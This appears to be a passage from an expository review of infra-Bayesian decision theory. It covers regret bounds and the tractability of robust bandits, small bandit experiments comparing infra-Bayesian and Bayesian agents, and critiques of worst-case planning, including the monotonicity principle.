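The framework also covers rounds with several steps. Suppose each round has $H$ steps, $S$ possible states and $A$ actions, and a hypothesis gives a credal set for what follows each action in each state. Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of about $\sqrt{H^2S^3AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. They assume that under at least one permitted behavior of the environment, the expected remaining reward in a round never exceeds 1. Their bound on the average shortfall per round falls like $1/\sqrt T$, compared with $1/\sqrt[3]{T}$ for the best earlier bound. But their algorithm may need an impractical amount of computation.

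### Which problems a computer can handle

Computation matters here, since one argument for partial descriptions was that agents are too small to model their worlds. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe a class of problems with an efficient learner. Actions $x$ and outcomes $y$ are points in two balls, which may have many dimensions, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis restricts only the average outcome, through linear equations

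$$Cy+Bx+d=0.$$

Every action must have at least one permitted average outcome. The solutions of the equations must also do more than touch the edge of the outcome ball, and a number $S$ between 0 and 1 measures the margin.

For example, suppose an agent chooses a number $x$ from −1 to 1, the outcome is a point $(y_1,y_2)$ in the unit disc, and the reward is $y_1$. The true hypothesis is that $y_1+y_2$ equals $x$ on average, but it doesn't specify how the total is divided. If the agent chooses $x=0$, its average reward could be as low as about −0.71. If it chooses $x=1$, the worst possible average outcome is $(0,1)$, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0. No other choice has a better guarantee. To find this choice, the agent needs to learn the rule for the sum but not what determines the division.

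Kosoy and Pathak prove that one learner works for every horizon $T$ and every true hypothesis in this class. Its running time is polynomial in $T$ and the size of the problem's description, and its regret satisfies

$$R_T\le\tilde O\Bigl(\bigl[q+(1+S^{-1})^2\lVert b\rVert^2\,q\,d_D\bigr]\sqrt T\Bigr)+O\bigl(C_r/T\bigr).$$

Here $d_D$ is the dimension of the outcomes, $q$ is one more than the dimensions of actions and outcomes combined, $b$ describes how the reward depends on the outcome after both balls are rescaled to radius 1, and $C_r$ is the range of possible rewards. $\tilde O$ omits logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on $\sqrt T$ by more than logarithmic factors, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, for which that limit was already known. Kosoy and Pathak first reached $T^{2/3}$, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved this to $\sqrt T$.

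The learner assumes the worst outcome each hypothesis allows, but it is optimistic about which hypothesis is true. It keeps a record of the actions it has tried and their average outcomes. To score an action, it takes the reward for each possible outcome, adds a penalty if the outcome doesn't fit the record, and uses the lowest total. A bad outcome therefore lowers an action's score much only if experience makes that outcome plausible. The learner repeats the highest-scoring action until the average outcome strays too far from the record, then updates the record and chooses again. The number of updates grows only logarithmically with $T$. The learner never discovers freedom that the environment doesn't use, but it loses no reward as a result.

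Small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes lie in a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent), or the actions lie in a cube, even finding the best action for a known hypothesis is NP-hard. Kosoy and Pathak prove this by encoding the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. They also construct a case where finding the best action for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard. So partial hypotheses can be easier to write down than complete ones but still be hard to use.

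### Experiments with small bandits

Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian program that handles problems with a few actions and no lasting state. In a first check, they gave it a single distribution for each hypothesis, and it performed identically to an ordinary Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits.

In the next test, the first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process sets both probabilities anew each round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its worst case is when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, where it loses an average of 0.3 a round compared with an agent that knew them. An agent that always pulls the first arm could lose 0.5 a round, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8.

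This is a weak victory over Bayesian agents, because each one in the test was certain of one corner of the permitted range. Aryal and colleagues point out that an agent with a uniform prior over the range would also have chosen the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't learn here either. It would keep pulling the second arm even if the first gave higher rewards for a thousand rounds, because under its only hypothesis the first arm could stop doing better at any moment.

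The Newcomb test used \$1 in the transparent box and \$10 in the opaque one, with a predictor of accuracy $a$. An agent that takes only the opaque box with probability $p$ earns on average

$$10\bigl[p(2a-1)+1-a\bigr]+1-p.$$

This increases with $p$ exactly when $a$ is above 0.55, and the program switched policies at that point. Since the program already had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, the test confirms only that it can compare policies.

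The *trap bandit* does involve learning, because the agent doesn't know which of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which does so with probability 0.3. In a safe world, neither arm carries any risk of loss. In a risky world, the arm that gives the reward more often also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which, but not to whether the world is risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with a greedy Bayesian, which always picks the arm with the highest expected reward, and with an agent that uses *Thompson sampling*, drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting on it. Regret here is the expected shortfall in reward compared with the best policy for someone who knows the actual world.

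| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior probability of a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
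| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, which would make the average loss per pull 9.6. In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the trapped arm once, while the greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior pulled it about 63 times. In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent learned which arm gave rewards more often but then avoided it, typically in 99 of 100 rounds, losing 0.4 each time.

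With the same figures, a Bayesian agent that assigns probability $\rho$ to a risky world values the arm that pays more often at $0.7-10\rho$ and the other at 0.3, so it avoids the first arm whenever $\rho$ is above 4 percent. The Bayesian therefore did badly because its prior was both wrong and very confident. A prior of 5 percent on the risky world would have made it about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The infra-Bayesian agent is most useful to someone who can't say whether the chance of a trap is above or below 4 percent and who minds the catastrophe much more than the lost income.

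### How much pessimism is left?

A meteor could come through the ceiling whatever an agent does. An agent that planned for the worst of everything that might happen would therefore prefer actions that keep some value even if one did, such as saying goodbye to its family. Suppose playing a slot machine is worth 0.6 on an ordinary day and 0 if a meteor strikes, while saying goodbye is worth 0.1 either way. The worst case is 0 for playing and 0.1 for saying goodbye, so the agent would always choose to say goodbye.

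Kosoy and Appel reply that an infra-Bayesian agent averages across its hypotheses. If it assigns 5 percent probability to a hypothesis under which a meteor may strike and 95 percent to an ordinary day, playing is worth 0.57 and saying goodbye is still worth 0.1. The agent can also have a hypothesis that puts a low upper limit on the chance of a strike, and it can learn to rely on that hypothesis. Kosoy concludes that the agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

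This answers the meteor objection, but someone still has to decide which uncertainties get prior weights and which belong inside a hypothesis. In the trap bandit, Aryal and colleagues put the question of whether the world is safe inside a hypothesis, so the agent assumed the worst, although it could have investigated by pulling the suspicious arm. Had "the world is safe" been a separate hypothesis, an agent with low regret in Appel and Kosoy's sense would have had to approach an average of 0.7 in safe worlds. To do that, it must try the suspicious arm and sometimes lose 1,000. Over a long enough series, the loss hardly affects the average, but an agent that must avoid even one catastrophe can't have this guarantee.

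Kosoy's main argument for planning for the worst case is that it gives the agent a guarantee if its hypothesis is true, whereas planning for the best case gives no guarantee. A Bayesian can answer that maximin is just a way of choosing a prior. If the agent can randomise unpredictably, its maximin choice is also a best choice for some Bayesian who expects the least favourable distribution. In the bandit with two intervals, this Bayesian believes the arms give a reward with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4.

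But the least favourable distribution depends on what the agent wants. If it earned a dollar each time an arm *failed* to pay, the corresponding Bayesian would believe the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.8. Maximin also constrains the agent more than such a prior does. A Bayesian who expects an opponent to play rock, paper and scissors equally often may play rock every time, while a maximin agent must mix its moves.

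### Acting as if nothing were bad

Planning for the worst case has a strange consequence in infra-Bayesian physicalism, where the agent cares about which programs the universe runs. The agent can never rule out that a program is already running somewhere. If running it would be bad, the worst case is that it is already running, so starting it doesn't make the worst case any worse. As a result, the agent can only act as if no event had negative value, which Kosoy calls the *monotonicity principle*.

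David Matolcsi, a critic of the theory, argues that the problem extends beyond physicalism. Suppose an agent can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. The agent knows nothing about what happens inside quarks, so it assumes that they contain huge numbers of exact copies of this torture and none of the child enjoying the ice cream. If further copies of the same suffering matter less and less, one more adds almost nothing, so the agent chooses the torture for the sake of the ice cream.

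The argument needs only complete ignorance about some part of the universe and this assumption about copies. Physicalism assumes that extra copies don't matter at all, but a weaker assumption is enough. For example, if the badness of $n$ copies grows like $\sqrt n$, after a trillion copies one more adds only about one two-millionth as much badness as the first did.

A Bayesian can share the assumption about copies without reaching this conclusion. In a vast universe, it would expect many copies of both the torture and the ice cream, and no more of one than of the other. One more instance of either then matters less by a similar factor, so the torture still outweighs the ice cream. The worst-case rule gives a different result because it assumes that the unseen parts of the universe are full of bad events and contain no good ones.

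Kosoy replies that the principle follows only if the agent's hypotheses allow anything to be running somewhere. An infra-Bayesian agent outside physicalism could give half its weight to a hypothesis without hidden copies. If the torture is worth −1,000 and the ice cream 1, that hypothesis contributes −499.5 to the value of accepting, while the other contributes about +0.5, so the agent refuses. I think this is a good answer to Matolcsi's more general claim. But no observation could reveal what the quarks contain, so the refusal depends entirely on the prior, and the reply to the meteor objection doesn't help.

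Physicalism can't block the argument that way. Kosoy chose its unrestricted openness because hypotheses then behave well mathematically when the agent adopts a more detailed description of the world. She conjectures that this matters for learning, but nobody knows whether it is necessary. Counting every copy in full would also block the argument, because one more victim would then be as bad as the first. But physicalism relies on copies not counting.

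Kosoy has also suggested that the principle may do less harm than it seems to, because an agent that spends resources on causing suffering can't use them to create something good. Matolcsi rejects this defence, and the ice cream example shows that it is weak, because the suffering there is the means to the good. Kosoy regards the conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to physicalism, and she admits that every solution she knows of requires accepting something philosophically strange.
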